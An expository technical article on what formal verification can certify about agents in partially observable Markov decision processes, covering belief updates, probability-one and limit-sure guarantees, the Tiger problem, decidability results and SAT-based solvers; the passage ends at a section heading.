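# What formal guarantees can and cannot certify about an agent that is uncertain of its own state

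## An agent that cannot see its own state, and what success can mean

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without knowing its exact state. At each step the agent chooses an action, the world changes in a partly random way, and the agent receives an observation that usually gives only partial information about the new state. Karl Johan Åström described the model in operations research in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) made it familiar in artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot overshoots when it moves, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner. It can be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but unsure whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. Vehicle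 collision avoidance and medical treatment under an uncertain diagnosis have the same structure.

Much of the applied work on POMDPs looks for behaviour that earns a high average reward. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, is concerned with the probability that the agent can complete a task, and whether that probability can be proved. Small changes to a claim can determine whether it can be checked. An algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability one, but no algorithm can decide in general whether there are policies that reach it with probability as close to one as you like. Checking whether a particular controller reaches the goal with probability 0.97 takes a routine calculation.

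### The model and the belief

A POMDP has a finite set $Q$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a finite set $O$ of observations, a transition function $T$ and a starting distribution over states. The transition function gives the probability $T(o, q' \mid q, a)$ that, when the agent takes action $a$ in state $q$, the world moves to state $q'$ and the agent receives observation $o$. A run is one infinite history of the world, in the order state, action, observation, state and so on. The agent sees the actions and observations but not the states. If every observation identifies the state, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, or MDP. If there is only one possible observation, the agent is blind and learns only that time has passed.

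What the agent can know at any moment fits into one object, the belief. This is the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and observed so far. When the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule yields the new belief $b'$:

$$b'(q') = \frac{\sum_{q} b(q)\, T(o, q' \mid q, a)}{\sum_{q''} \sum_{q} b(q)\, T(o, q'' \mid q, a)}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of every way of arriving in $q'$ while receiving $o$. The denominator is the probability of receiving $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, a fuller record of its past would add no information about the present state.

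Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 holds the goal and looks different from the rest, while cells 1, 2 and 4 look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 becomes 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, which gives the agent good reason to think it is in cell 4, at the eastern end.

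However, the list of cells the agent might be in has not changed. That list is the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. To update the support, the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. Four states allow at most fifteen supports but infinitely many beliefs, which is why the algorithms for success with probability one mostly work on supports. Several papers in the verification literature, including *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013), use the word "belief" for the support.

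A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the actions and observations so far. The definition doesn't limit memory, so a policy may respond differently to each of infinitely many histories. A finite-state controller is a policy that uses only finitely many memory states, as does any controller an engineer can build. One rule chooses the action based on the current memory state, and another updates that state after each observation.

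Once such a controller is fixed, no choices remain in the model, and the world's state and the controller's memory together evolve randomly as a finite Markov chain. At each step, the controller samples an action based on its memory, the world produces a random next state and observation, and the controller samples its new memory. Standard methods for Markov chains can then compute the probability of success from the probabilities of these steps.

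When the task is to reach a target, an agent with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable success probability. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a short argument for this in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has a success probability within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best achievable. Its chance of reaching the target within $k$ steps approaches its total chance as $k$ grows, so for some finite $k$ the difference is at most $\varepsilon/2$. A controller that copies the policy for $k$ steps and then acts arbitrarily is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and it has only finitely many histories to remember.

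### Objectives: which runs count as success

An objective is the set of runs that count as success. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) list the usual objectives in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*. Let $X$ be a set of states.

- Reachability: the run visits $X$ at least once. A delivery robot gets to the right office.
- Safety: the run never leaves $X$. The robot never enters the stairwell.
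- Büchi: the run visits $X$ infinitely often. The robot keeps coming back to its charger.
- coBüchi: from some point on, the run never leaves $X$. The robot may wander at first but eventually settles in the permitted wing for good.

Parity objectives cover all of these and more. The modeller gives each state a whole number, its priority, and a run succeeds if the smallest priority it meets infinitely often is even. Priority 0 on $X$ and 1 elsewhere gives the Büchi objective, and priority 2 on $X$ and 1 elsewhere gives coBüchi. Three priorities are enough to express a conditional demand. If repairs have priority 0, faults priority 1 and everything else priority 2, a run fails exactly when faults go on forever and repairs do not. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) describes parity objectives in general as requiring later good events to override bad ones. It uses the largest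 recurring priority instead of the smallest. The difference is harmless, but it can mislead someone comparing two theorems about "priorities 1, 2 and 3".

Engineers seldom write priorities by hand. They write formulas in linear temporal logic, or LTL, in which F means "at some time from now on" and G means "at all times from now on". Two short formulas show the style:

- $F\,b \wedge G\,\neg h$: reach $b$ at some time, and never touch the hazard $h$.
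- $G\,\neg a \wedge G\,F\,b$: always avoid $a$, and keep returning to $b$.

In the second formula, $G\,F\,b$ means that at every moment there is a later visit to $b$, which is the Büchi objective. Swapping the operators gives $F\,G\,b$, the coBüchi objective. A standard construction turns any LTL formula into a parity objective on a larger model, which includes an automaton that tracks the run's progress.

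All these objectives refer to the true states of the run, so the agent may reach its target without finding out. Even an infinite record of observations might not show whether the run succeeded. Researchers call an objective visible when the observations always show whether it was met.

### Five levels of guarantee

Fix a POMDP, a starting belief $b_0$ and an objective $\Phi$, and write $P^{\sigma}(\Phi)$ for the probability that policy $\sigma$ meets the objective. The value is the supremum of these probabilities over all policies:

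$$\mathrm{val}(b_0) = \sup_{\sigma} P^{\sigma}(\Phi)$$

A supremum is a least upper bound, and there may be no policy that attains it. This separates two of the five levels at which one can claim that the agent can succeed.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| Positive | Some policy has $P^{\sigma}(\Phi) > 0$ |
| Above a threshold $\lambda$ | Some policy has $P^{\sigma}(\Phi) \geq \lambda$ |
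| Limit-sure | For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has $P^{\sigma}(\Phi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$ |
| Almost-sure | One policy has $P^{\sigma}(\Phi) = 1$ |
| Sure | Under one policy, every possible run is in $\Phi$ |

Limit-sure success is equivalent to a value of one. If the threshold is below one, each row of the table implies the row above it, but the reverse implications do not hold in general.

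A policy can succeed almost surely, meaning with probability one, without being certain to succeed. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will see heads with probability one, but an endless run of tails is still possible. Contingent planning, an older branch of AI planning, requires plans that work whatever happens. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) gives examples in which no contingent plan works because a run could stay in one state forever, yet an almost-sure policy exists because that run has probability zero. For safety, almost-sure and sure success are equivalent, because a run that breaks a safety rule does so after finitely many steps, and any finite history that can occur has positive probability. An analyst who wants almost-sure safety can therefore treat chance as an adversary, as *POMDPs under Probabilistic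 Semantics* (2013) notes.

Limit-sure and almost-sure success can differ for a different reason, which has much to do with hidden information. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) shows that the two coincide for parity objectives in robust MDPs, where the agent sees its state and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. In a POMDP they can differ even for plain reachability, as in the Tiger problem below.

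Chatterjee and colleagues gave two practical arguments in 2013 for caring about probability one. A threshold such as 0.99 is hard to justify when the model is a simplification, and a claim of probability one remains true despite errors in the transition probabilities. The second argument is easy to see for a finite-state controller. The controller and the world form a finite Markov chain. With probability one, the chain eventually enters a set of states it can never leave and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. Whether all such sets are good depends only on which transitions are possible. The result is therefore still correct if an engineer has written 0.9 where the true probability is 0.8, but it may be wrong if the model omits a possible transition.

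### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues introduced the field's best-known small example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. In their version, the agent gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the wrong one and loses 1 each time it listens, and the game resets after a door opens. In the episodic version, the game ends when a door opens, and the objective is to reach the state in which the agent has opened the safe door. The agent can listen as many times as it likes without penalty.

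Each side has probability one half at the start, and listening does not move the tiger. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger $m$ times on the left and $n$ times on the right. If the tiger is on the left, that sequence of sounds had probability $0.85^m \cdot 0.15^n$. If it is on the right, the sequence had probability $0.15^m \cdot 0.85^n$. Bayes' rule compares the two, the common factors cancel, and only the lead $k = m - n$ remains. When one side has a lead of $k$, the probability that the tiger really is there is

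$$p_k = \frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}$$

A policy that listens until one side leads by $k$ and then opens the other door stops with probability one, because a long enough streak of identical sounds eventually occurs. When it stops, its belief in the leading side is exactly $p_k$, whichever side that is, so its overall success probability is also $p_k$. The average number of listens follows from the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers.

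| Lead $k$ before opening | Probability of the safe door | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 |

As $k$ grows, $p_k$ tends to one, so the value of the game is one and the agent is limit-sure to succeed. Each step down the table requires only roughly one and a half more listens.

Yet no policy succeeds with probability one. A policy that never opens a door never reaches the goal, so its success probability is zero. Any other policy opens a door with positive probability after some finite history that itself has positive probability. After finitely many listens, the tiger still has a positive probability of being on either side, because 0.15 raised to any power is greater than zero. The agent therefore has a positive probability of opening the tiger's door, so its success probability is less than one.

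Each policy in the table is better than the last, but they approach the policy that listens forever, which is worthless. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) gives a similar blind example with two actions, "wait" and "commit". Suitable policies there reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one, but in the limit they become a policy that always waits. A single policy is enough to demonstrate almost-sure success, but demonstrating limit-sure success takes a sequence of policies, whose limit may be useless.

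Belly and colleagues make a small change to the sensor by adding two signals, one that can occur only when the tiger is on the left and one that can occur only when it is on the right, each with a small probability. With this change, an agent can succeed with probability one by listening until it gets one of these signals and then opening the door away from the tiger. It still does not succeed surely, because neither signal might ever come.

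The example also shows that the robustness of probability-one claims does not extend to limit-sure claims. If listening is right exactly half the time, sounds carry no information and the value drops to one half, so the limit-sure answer is no. At any other accuracy strictly between zero and one, the value is one and the limit-sure answer is yes. The possible transitions are the same in all these cases, and the almost-sure answer is always no.

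### Four questions

People who argue about whether someone has "guaranteed" an autonomous system often mix up four questions, each of which has a different answer in the Tiger game.

Whether a good policy exists depends on the required probability of success. Some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99, but none succeeds with probability one.

The value here is one. It describes what the best policies can approach, not how well an installed policy performs. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can compute the value or even approximate it, though programs can often find upper and lower bounds on it.

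The policy that waits for a lead of two succeeds with probability 0.970. Kaelbling and colleagues found this policy optimal for their discounted rewards, so an agent that is optimal in their sense picks the tiger's door three times in a hundred. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the optimal policy waited for a lead of five, which by the same arithmetic is right about 96 per cent of the time. Maximising reward balances penalties against each other and does not by itself guarantee any particular probability of success.

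A lower bound on one policy's success probability is also a lower bound on the value, because the value is at least as high as what any policy achieves. The reverse does not hold, since a given controller can perform poorly even when the value is one. An upper bound on the value is also an upper bound on every policy's success probability, including policies that nobody has thought of.

A certificate answers one of these three questions. It is a finite object that an algorithm can use to confirm a claim about the model, ideally with much less work than it took to find the certificate. For fully observed MDPs, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds certificates for lower and upper bounds on probabilities from solutions to systems of linear inequalities. A checker can substitute a solution into the inequalities and see whether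 they hold, without trusting the program that found it.

Other certificates concern a single policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) tests eight temporal specifications in a grid world, with one policy that satisfies each specification and one that does not. The certificate was valid for all eight satisfying policies, and an independent model checker computed their success probability as 1.0. It was invalid for the other policies, whose success probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. A policy that fails a certificate of almost-sure success may therefore succeed rarely or most of the time.

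No certificate of this sort can show that the model matches the world, because it takes the model as given. Kaelbling and colleagues state that their planning problem starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Suppose the designer of the Tiger agent believes that listening is right with probability 0.85 and proves, correctly, that waiting for a lead of four succeeds with probability 0.999. The proof is still sound if the model is wrong, but the actual success probability can be lower. If the true accuracy is 0.65, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.92. If the errors are not independent, and an echo makes an agent that first hears the wrong side hear it every time, more listening doesn't help and the success probability stays at 0.85 whatever lead the agent waits for.

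Trials can supply limited evidence about the match. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers a tester who can sample an unknown finite MDP but cannot read its transition probabilities. For a widely used type of certificate, the model's size and the desired confidence are not enough to determine how many samples will suffice to learn a correct certificate or check a proposed one. This is because a transition can be rare but necessary for progress. If it has probability $\varepsilon$, then $N$ attempts all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts all miss it more than a third of the time, and the tester does not know beforehand how small $\varepsilon$ might be.

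## Theorems about success with probability one

If an agent can succeed with probability one from some belief, it can do so from every other belief with the same support. Suppose policy $\sigma$ meets the objective $\Phi$ with probability one from belief $b$. Its success probability is an average over the states the agent might be in:

$$P^{\sigma}_b(\Phi) = \sum_{q} b(q)\, P^{\sigma}_q(\Phi)$$

None of the probabilities on the right exceeds one, so the average equals one only if $P^{\sigma}_q(\Phi) = 1$ for every state $q$ with $b(q) > 0$. The same policy therefore succeeds with probability one from any belief with the same support, meaning the same set of states with positive probability. A support is winning if some policy succeeds from it with probability one. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) states the result for agents that must reach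 a goal while avoiding hazards, but the argument holds for any objective.

A finite POMDP has finitely many supports, and a finite search can find the winning ones for reachability and Büchi objectives. This search fails for coBüchi objectives, and no other algorithm works unless one limits the agent's memory.

### The belief-support model and the search for winning supports

The belief-support model is a finite, fully observed model whose states are the supports of the original POMDP. If the agent takes action $a$ with support $s$ and then observes $o$, the new support is

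$$s_{a,o} = \{\, q' : T(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0 \text{ for some } q \in s \,\}$$

The model has a transition from $s$ to $s_{a,o}$ for every observation $o$ that can follow action $a$. With $n$ states, there are at most $2^n - 1$ supports. Often far fewer can arise, because states that look different never share a support.

A 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues gives the following search in more general notation. The search works on pairs $(q, s)$, where $s$ is the support and $q$ is a state in it, possibly the true one. For reachability, we can assume that a run stays in a target state once it gets there.

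1. Put all supports on a list $Z$.
2. For each support $s$ in $Z$, call an action allowed if every support it can lead to is also in $Z$.
3. Mark every pair $(q, s)$ in which $s$ is in $Z$ and $q$ is a target. Then mark each pair from which some allowed action leads, with positive probability, to a marked pair. Continue until there are no more pairs to mark.
4. Delete from $Z$ every support that has an unmarked pair.
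5. If step 4 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop. $Z$ is now the set of winning supports.

The search never deletes a winning support. Suppose all deletions so far were correct and the pair $(q, s)$ remains unmarked. If a policy that starts with support $s$ ever takes an action that can lead to a deleted support, it fails with positive probability. Otherwise, it uses only allowed actions, and these never lead from $q$ to the target.

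Every support left at the end is winning, because the agent can reach the target with probability one by choosing uniformly at random among the allowed actions. From every remaining pair, some path of allowed actions leads to the target, and this policy follows that path with positive probability. Since there are finitely many pairs, there are a number of steps $N$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that the agent reaches the target within $N$ steps with probability at least $p$ from any remaining pair. The probability that it misses the target for $kN$ steps is then at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. The policy depends only on the current support, so the agent has to remember only that.

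Almost-sure Büchi objectives need no separate search because they are equivalent to almost-sure reachability in a modified model. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) describes the reduction, which adds one new final state and gives every target state some probability of jumping to it. An agent that visits targets infinitely often gets infinitely many chances to jump, so it reaches the final state with probability one. Conversely, a policy with a positive probability of visiting targets only finitely often also has a positive probability of never jumping.

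### Two cells that look alike

An agent is in cell A or cell B and cannot tell which. Moving right from A reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, but moving right from B is fatal. Moving left has the same effects with A and B swapped. The agent can also scan, which reveals the cell with probability 0.1 and otherwise reveals nothing. It can see when it has reached the goal.

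The supports are {A, B}, {A}, {B}, {goal} and {dead}. In the first round, every action is allowed. The search marks all pairs except the one for the dead agent, then deletes {dead}. In the second round, moving left or right from {A, B} is no longer allowed, since either move might lead to {dead}.

| Support | Allowed actions in round two | A path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | scan | scan reveals the cell, then continue as below |
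| {A} | right, scan | right |
| {B} | left, scan | left |
| {goal} | any | already there |

Every pair in the table has a path to the goal, whichever cell is the true one, so the search deletes nothing more and stops. Therefore {A, B} is a winning support, and an agent that scans until it learns its cell and then keeps moving the right way succeeds with probability one.

If the scanner reveals the cell with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, none of these steps changes. The agent still succeeds with probability one, but it needs a thousand scans on average instead of ten, and 4,603 scans instead of 44 to have a 99 per cent chance of learning its cell. A theorem about probability one does not limit how long success takes, so an engineer with a deadline must calculate that separately.

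Suppose that every scan reports the right cell with probability 0.1 and the wrong cell with probability 0.01. Either reading can now come from either cell, so the support stays {A, B} however often the agent scans. Moving is still not allowed, so the search deletes {A, B}. Almost-sure success is now impossible, although this sensor is much more informative than an error-free one that reports a cell once in a thousand scans. Limit-sure success remains possible, as in the Tiger problem. An agent that waits until one cell leads by three readings picks the right direction with probability 1000/1001. Lowering the rate of correct readings from 0.1 to 0.001 left the set of possible transitions unchanged, while the 1 per cent error rate added new ones.

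A third scanner shows why the search has to examine each state inside a support. Suppose it fires with probability 0.1 in cell A and never in B. If the agent is in B, scanning leaves the support at {A, B} forever. The pair (B, {A, B}) therefore has no allowed path to the goal, and the search correctly deletes {A, B}. Looking only at supports would miss this. In the belief-support model, a scan leads from {A, B} either to {A} or back to {A, B}, and treating these as random transitions with fixed positive probabilities would wrongly imply that repeated scanning reaches {A}, and then the goal, with probability one. The best the agent can do is scan many times and move left if the scanner stays silent. With 44 scans, this strategy succeeds with probability 0.995.

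The literature does not always state this condition. Junges and colleagues describe an exact method that solves almost-sure reachability directly in the belief-support model, and the third scanner would pass by that description. Belly and colleagues prove only that supports the agent can reach almost surely in the POMDP are also almost surely reachable in the belief-support model, not the converse. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), a paper on tasks written in LTL, states that support information alone is inadequate and that one must find a policy under which all the underlying states win.

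### What the search costs

Deciding whether an agent can reach a target almost surely is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the input and $p$ is a polynomial. The problem is in this class because the search above runs in time at most quadratic in the size of the model of pairs, and that size is exponential in the number of states. "Complete" means that every other problem in EXPTIME can be translated into this one in polynomial time.

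Chatterjee and colleagues proved the second part in 2009. They started from alternating Turing machines, in which some choices favour acceptance and others favour rejection. With a polynomial amount of memory, such machines can decide exactly the problems in EXPTIME. An earlier construction had turned each of them into a game between a partially informed agent and an opponent. The 2009 proof replaces the opponent with a uniformly random choice among the opponent's options. If the agent can beat every opponent, it also succeeds against random choices. If some opponent can beat it within $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is now the number of states in the game, the random choices match that opponent's with probability at least $(1/n)^{2^n}$. This probability is tiny but positive, so the agent does not succeed with probability one.

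It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, and a polynomial-time algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem would yield one for every problem in EXPTIME. This applies to the worst case, and many individual models are easy.

The policy can also be complicated. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, there are $n$ circular tracks whose lengths are the first $n$ prime numbers. A blind agent starts at the beginning of a randomly chosen track and moves one place along it at each step. It can try to leave only once, which succeeds from the last place of a track and fails permanently from anywhere else. Since the agent does not know which track it is on, it has to wait until it would be in the last place on every track. With eight tracks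 there are only 77 places, but that moment first comes after 9,699,690 steps. Any controller that succeeds almost surely needs at least that many memory states, even if it can act at random. Finding the right policy is harder than storing an exponential number of memory states, since 24 bits are enough to count that far and a support can be stored with one bit per state.

Almost-sure success is easier to decide if the hidden information never changes. In a multi-environment MDP, the agent sees its state but does not know which of several fixed sets of transition probabilities applies. The two-cell task has this form, with "the agent is in A" and "the agent is in B" as the environments. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) shows that polynomial memory (PSPACE) suffices to decide almost-sure success in these models for Rabin objectives, which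 include coBüchi and parity. Almost-sure reachability is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out.

### Which questions an algorithm can decide

The 2013 paper by Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol shows which questions are decidable for Büchi, coBüchi and parity objectives. The table below adds reachability and safety, for which finite memory always suffices. "Unrestricted" means the policy may use infinite memory, "finite" means it must be a finite-state controller, and "EXPTIME" means EXPTIME-complete.

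| Objective | Almost-sure, unrestricted | Almost-sure, finite | Positive, unrestricted | Positive, finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | polynomial | polynomial |
| Safety | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Büchi | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | undecidable | EXPTIME |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Parity | undecidable | EXPTIME | undecidable | EXPTIME |

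Positive reachability is easy because the agent needs only some path to the target. If it chooses all its actions at random, it follows that path with positive probability. For positive coBüchi success, the agent needs a positive chance of reaching a state from which it could stay safe forever if it knew it was there. It can then act as if it were in that state, and it is right with positive probability. Fijalkow (2014) explains in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* that positive Büchi success is undecidable because it is equivalent to asking whether a blind agent has value one.

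Almost-sure coBüchi success is also undecidable for blind agents, for whom a policy amounts to a fixed infinite sequence of actions. A sequence succeeds if, with probability one, the agent visits the bad states only finitely often. It fails if the agent has a positive probability of visiting them infinitely often. Some sequence therefore succeeds exactly when not all sequences fail. No algorithm can decide whether all sequences fail, so none can decide whether some sequence succeeds. *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) recounts this argument.

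### What infinite memory adds

A repeated version of the Tiger problem shows what an agent can do with unlimited memory. Each time the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door. The agent must open the safe door infinitely often and the tiger's door only finitely often. This is a parity objective with priority 1 for opening the tiger's door, 2 for opening the safe door and 3 for everything else.

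An agent with unlimited memory can wait for a lead of one in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Its probabilities of error are then 0.150, 0.030, 0.005, 0.001 and so on, which sum to about 0.19 over all rounds. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that with probability one the agent makes only finitely many errors and therefore succeeds.

No finite-state controller can do this. Any sequence of sounds that leads it to open a door is possible with the tiger behind either door. The controller fails if it stops opening doors. If it keeps opening them, its probability of error in each round stays above some fixed positive number, so it meets the tiger infinitely often.

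The unrestricted agent's success, like limit-sure success in the one-round game, depends on the transition probabilities and not only on which transitions are possible, so a support does not contain enough information for such objectives. The same gap between finite and infinite memory must exist for coBüchi objectives, because if a finite-state controller always sufficed, the algorithm for finite-state controllers would also decide the unrestricted problem, which is undecidable.

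With a finite-state controller, the Markov chain of world and controller ends up in a recurrent class, a set of joint states that it never leaves. The controller succeeds almost surely on a coBüchi objective if and only if no reachable recurrent class contains a bad state. An algorithm can check this for any one controller, but there are infinitely many, so a search for a successful one also needs a bound on controller size.

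### Why the support is not enough for coBüchi

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the algorithm cannot consider only controllers that remember the support. Their example has six states that look alike, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. It must visit Y and Y′ only finitely often.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
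| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, equally likely | X or Z, equally likely |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′, equally likely | X′ or Z′, equally likely |

Each state has an incoming transition for each action, so the support always contains all six states. A policy that depends only on the support must therefore always play a, always play b, or choose between them with the same probabilities at every step. In all three cases, the agent visits Y and Y′ infinitely often.

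But the agent can succeed by playing a and b alternately. If it is in X when it plays a, it moves to X′, then returns to X when it plays b, and so on forever. Similarly, if it is in Z when it plays b, it alternates between Z and Z′. Otherwise it soon comes to Y or Y′, and each such visit gives it an even chance of entering one of these cycles, so with probability one it eventually does. The controller needs one bit of memory to record which action comes next, and the support carries no information about that bit. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version in which the agent can see every visit to the bad state, and the support is still not enough.

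Belly and colleagues show that solving the belief-support model as an ordinary MDP can give wrong answers in both directions, whether each support is given the highest or the lowest priority among its states. In their example, a blind agent is bound to end up in a bad state, but its support always includes a good state. Under the highest-priority rule the support counts as good, so the agent wrongly counts as successful in the model.

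The solution in the 2013 paper is to remember more. A controller's memory has three parts:

- the current support
- for each state, one bit that says whether the run would already be in a recurrent class if that were the true state
- for each state, a list of the sets of priorities that the recurrent classes reachable from it can have

The proof takes an arbitrary successful finite-state controller and merges all memory states that agree on these three things. The merged controller chooses at random among all the actions that the original memory states might have taken. It can therefore behave in ways the original could not, and most of the proof is spent showing that this does not spoil the recurrent classes.

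Counting the possible memories gives the bound. For a coBüchi objective on $n$ states there are at most $2^n$ supports and $2^n$ ways to set the bits. With two priorities there are four sets of priorities and so $2^4$ possible lists for each state, or $2^{4n}$ in all. The product is

$$2^n \cdot 2^n \cdot 2^{4n} = 2^{6n}$$

If any finite-state controller succeeds almost surely, then one with at most $2^{6n}$ memory states does. For parity objectives with $d$ priorities, the bound is $2^{3dn}$. Trying all controllers up to this size would take doubly exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by building the possible memories into the model and then running safety and reachability searches like the one above, which takes $2^{O(dn)}$ time.

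A year later, *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) made the method more practical by storing the bits only for states in the current support. It also dropped the lists, because a successful coBüchi controller can reach only recurrent classes without bad states. The exponential factor then depends on the size of the largest support that can arise instead of the total number of states. This makes it much smaller for a robot that is rarely unsure between more than a few positions.

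### Computing winning supports with SAT solvers

Early programs built the belief-support model explicitly, and their main obstacle was the number of supports. From 2015 on, researchers avoided this obstacle by using SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* presents an algorithm that looks for a controller with a fixed, small number of memory states. This problem is NP-complete, so a SAT solver is a natural choice.

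The formula has variables for the actions that the controller may take in each memory state and for how it may update its memory. Other variables represent which combinations of world state and memory state can arise, and which of these have a path to the goal of at most a given length. The formula requires every combination that can arise to have such a path. A solution describes a controller and contains the evidence that it works, so it serves as a certificate. The formula does not include the exact probabilities.

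This SAT-based method was compared with the best explicit program of the time, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. In one family of tasks, a robot had to cross a grid with walls and deadly traps. The explicit program solved the smallest instance, with 3,573 states, in 129 seconds and failed on all the larger ones. The SAT solver took 0.6 seconds on the smallest and 1,157 seconds on one with 39,273 states, but ran out of time on one with 47,581. The solver's times exclude building the formula. Two memory states were enough for every grid it finished, and five were enough when a robot had to escape a moving pursuer. Typical controllers were thus far smaller than the exponential worst case.

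If the solver finds no solution for paths of sufficient length, this proves that no controller of the chosen size works, although a larger one might. The user has to guess the size and the path length in advance.

Junges and colleagues removed the need to guess, and looked for a large set of winning supports instead of a single controller. Their program first finds a simple policy that wins from some supports. It then adds a "shortcut", an imaginary action that means "follow the known policy from here" and counts as success only in states from which that policy wins. With shortcuts, simple policies can win from more supports, and the program repeats these steps until it finds no new winning supports. Like the 2015 formula, theirs requires a path to the goal from each state that can arise, so it handles the third scanner correctly.

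The program stores only the largest winning supports it has found, because every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning. The union of two winning supports is winning if the same policy wins from both, but it is not always winning. For example, with the scanner that sometimes names the wrong cell, {A} and {B} are both winning but {A, B} is not.

The table gives results for six tasks on small grids, run on one core of a laptop. "First policy" is the time to find a policy that wins from the starting belief, and "full search" is the time until the program found no more winning supports.

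| Task | States | Belief supports | First policy (s) | Full search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a good rock, avoid bad ones | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 226 | 753 |
| Cross the grid with limited fuel | 302 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 2 | 3 |
| Evade a faster pursuer | 8,108 | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 576 | 613 |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 | 745 |
| Intercept an agent before it leaves | 4,705 | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 11 | 116 |
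| Find the exit among hidden traps | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | under 1 | 30 |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The task with 65 states has as many belief supports as the one with 13,021 states, because nearly all positions in the smaller task look alike. Junges and colleagues also gave a compressed form of the belief-support model to a standard model checker, which solved three of their twelve instances and ran out of time or memory on the other nine. The 2015 method did better. When the researchers picked its settings by hand for each instance, it was faster than the new program on the task of evading the pursuer, but it failed on the larger rock task.

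The method is sound, meaning that every support it reports is winning, but it can miss some winning supports, so a negative result is weaker than one from the exhaustive search. Missed supports matter less when the goal is to restrict a learning agent to winning supports at run time, because they only reduce the agent's options. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the method for this purpose and adds a way to compute winning supports in separate factors for models too large to treat whole.

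*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* extends the search to LTL tasks, where the automaton that tracks the task makes the model even larger. Its method searches for regions of the belief-support model in which the agent can remain forever, visiting each support again and again while satisfying the task with probability one, instead of listing every winning support. Any other winning support leads almost surely into the set found this way, so that set is sufficient, and the method can leave much of the exponentially large model unexplored.

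## Theorems about success above a given probability

Many tasks have no policy that succeeds with probability one. An engineer then wants to know whether some policy succeeds with probability above 0.9, or 0.99, but no algorithm can answer that question for every POMDP. The proof shows that no algorithm can answer it even for agents without sensors, which are a special case of POMDPs.

### Plans as words

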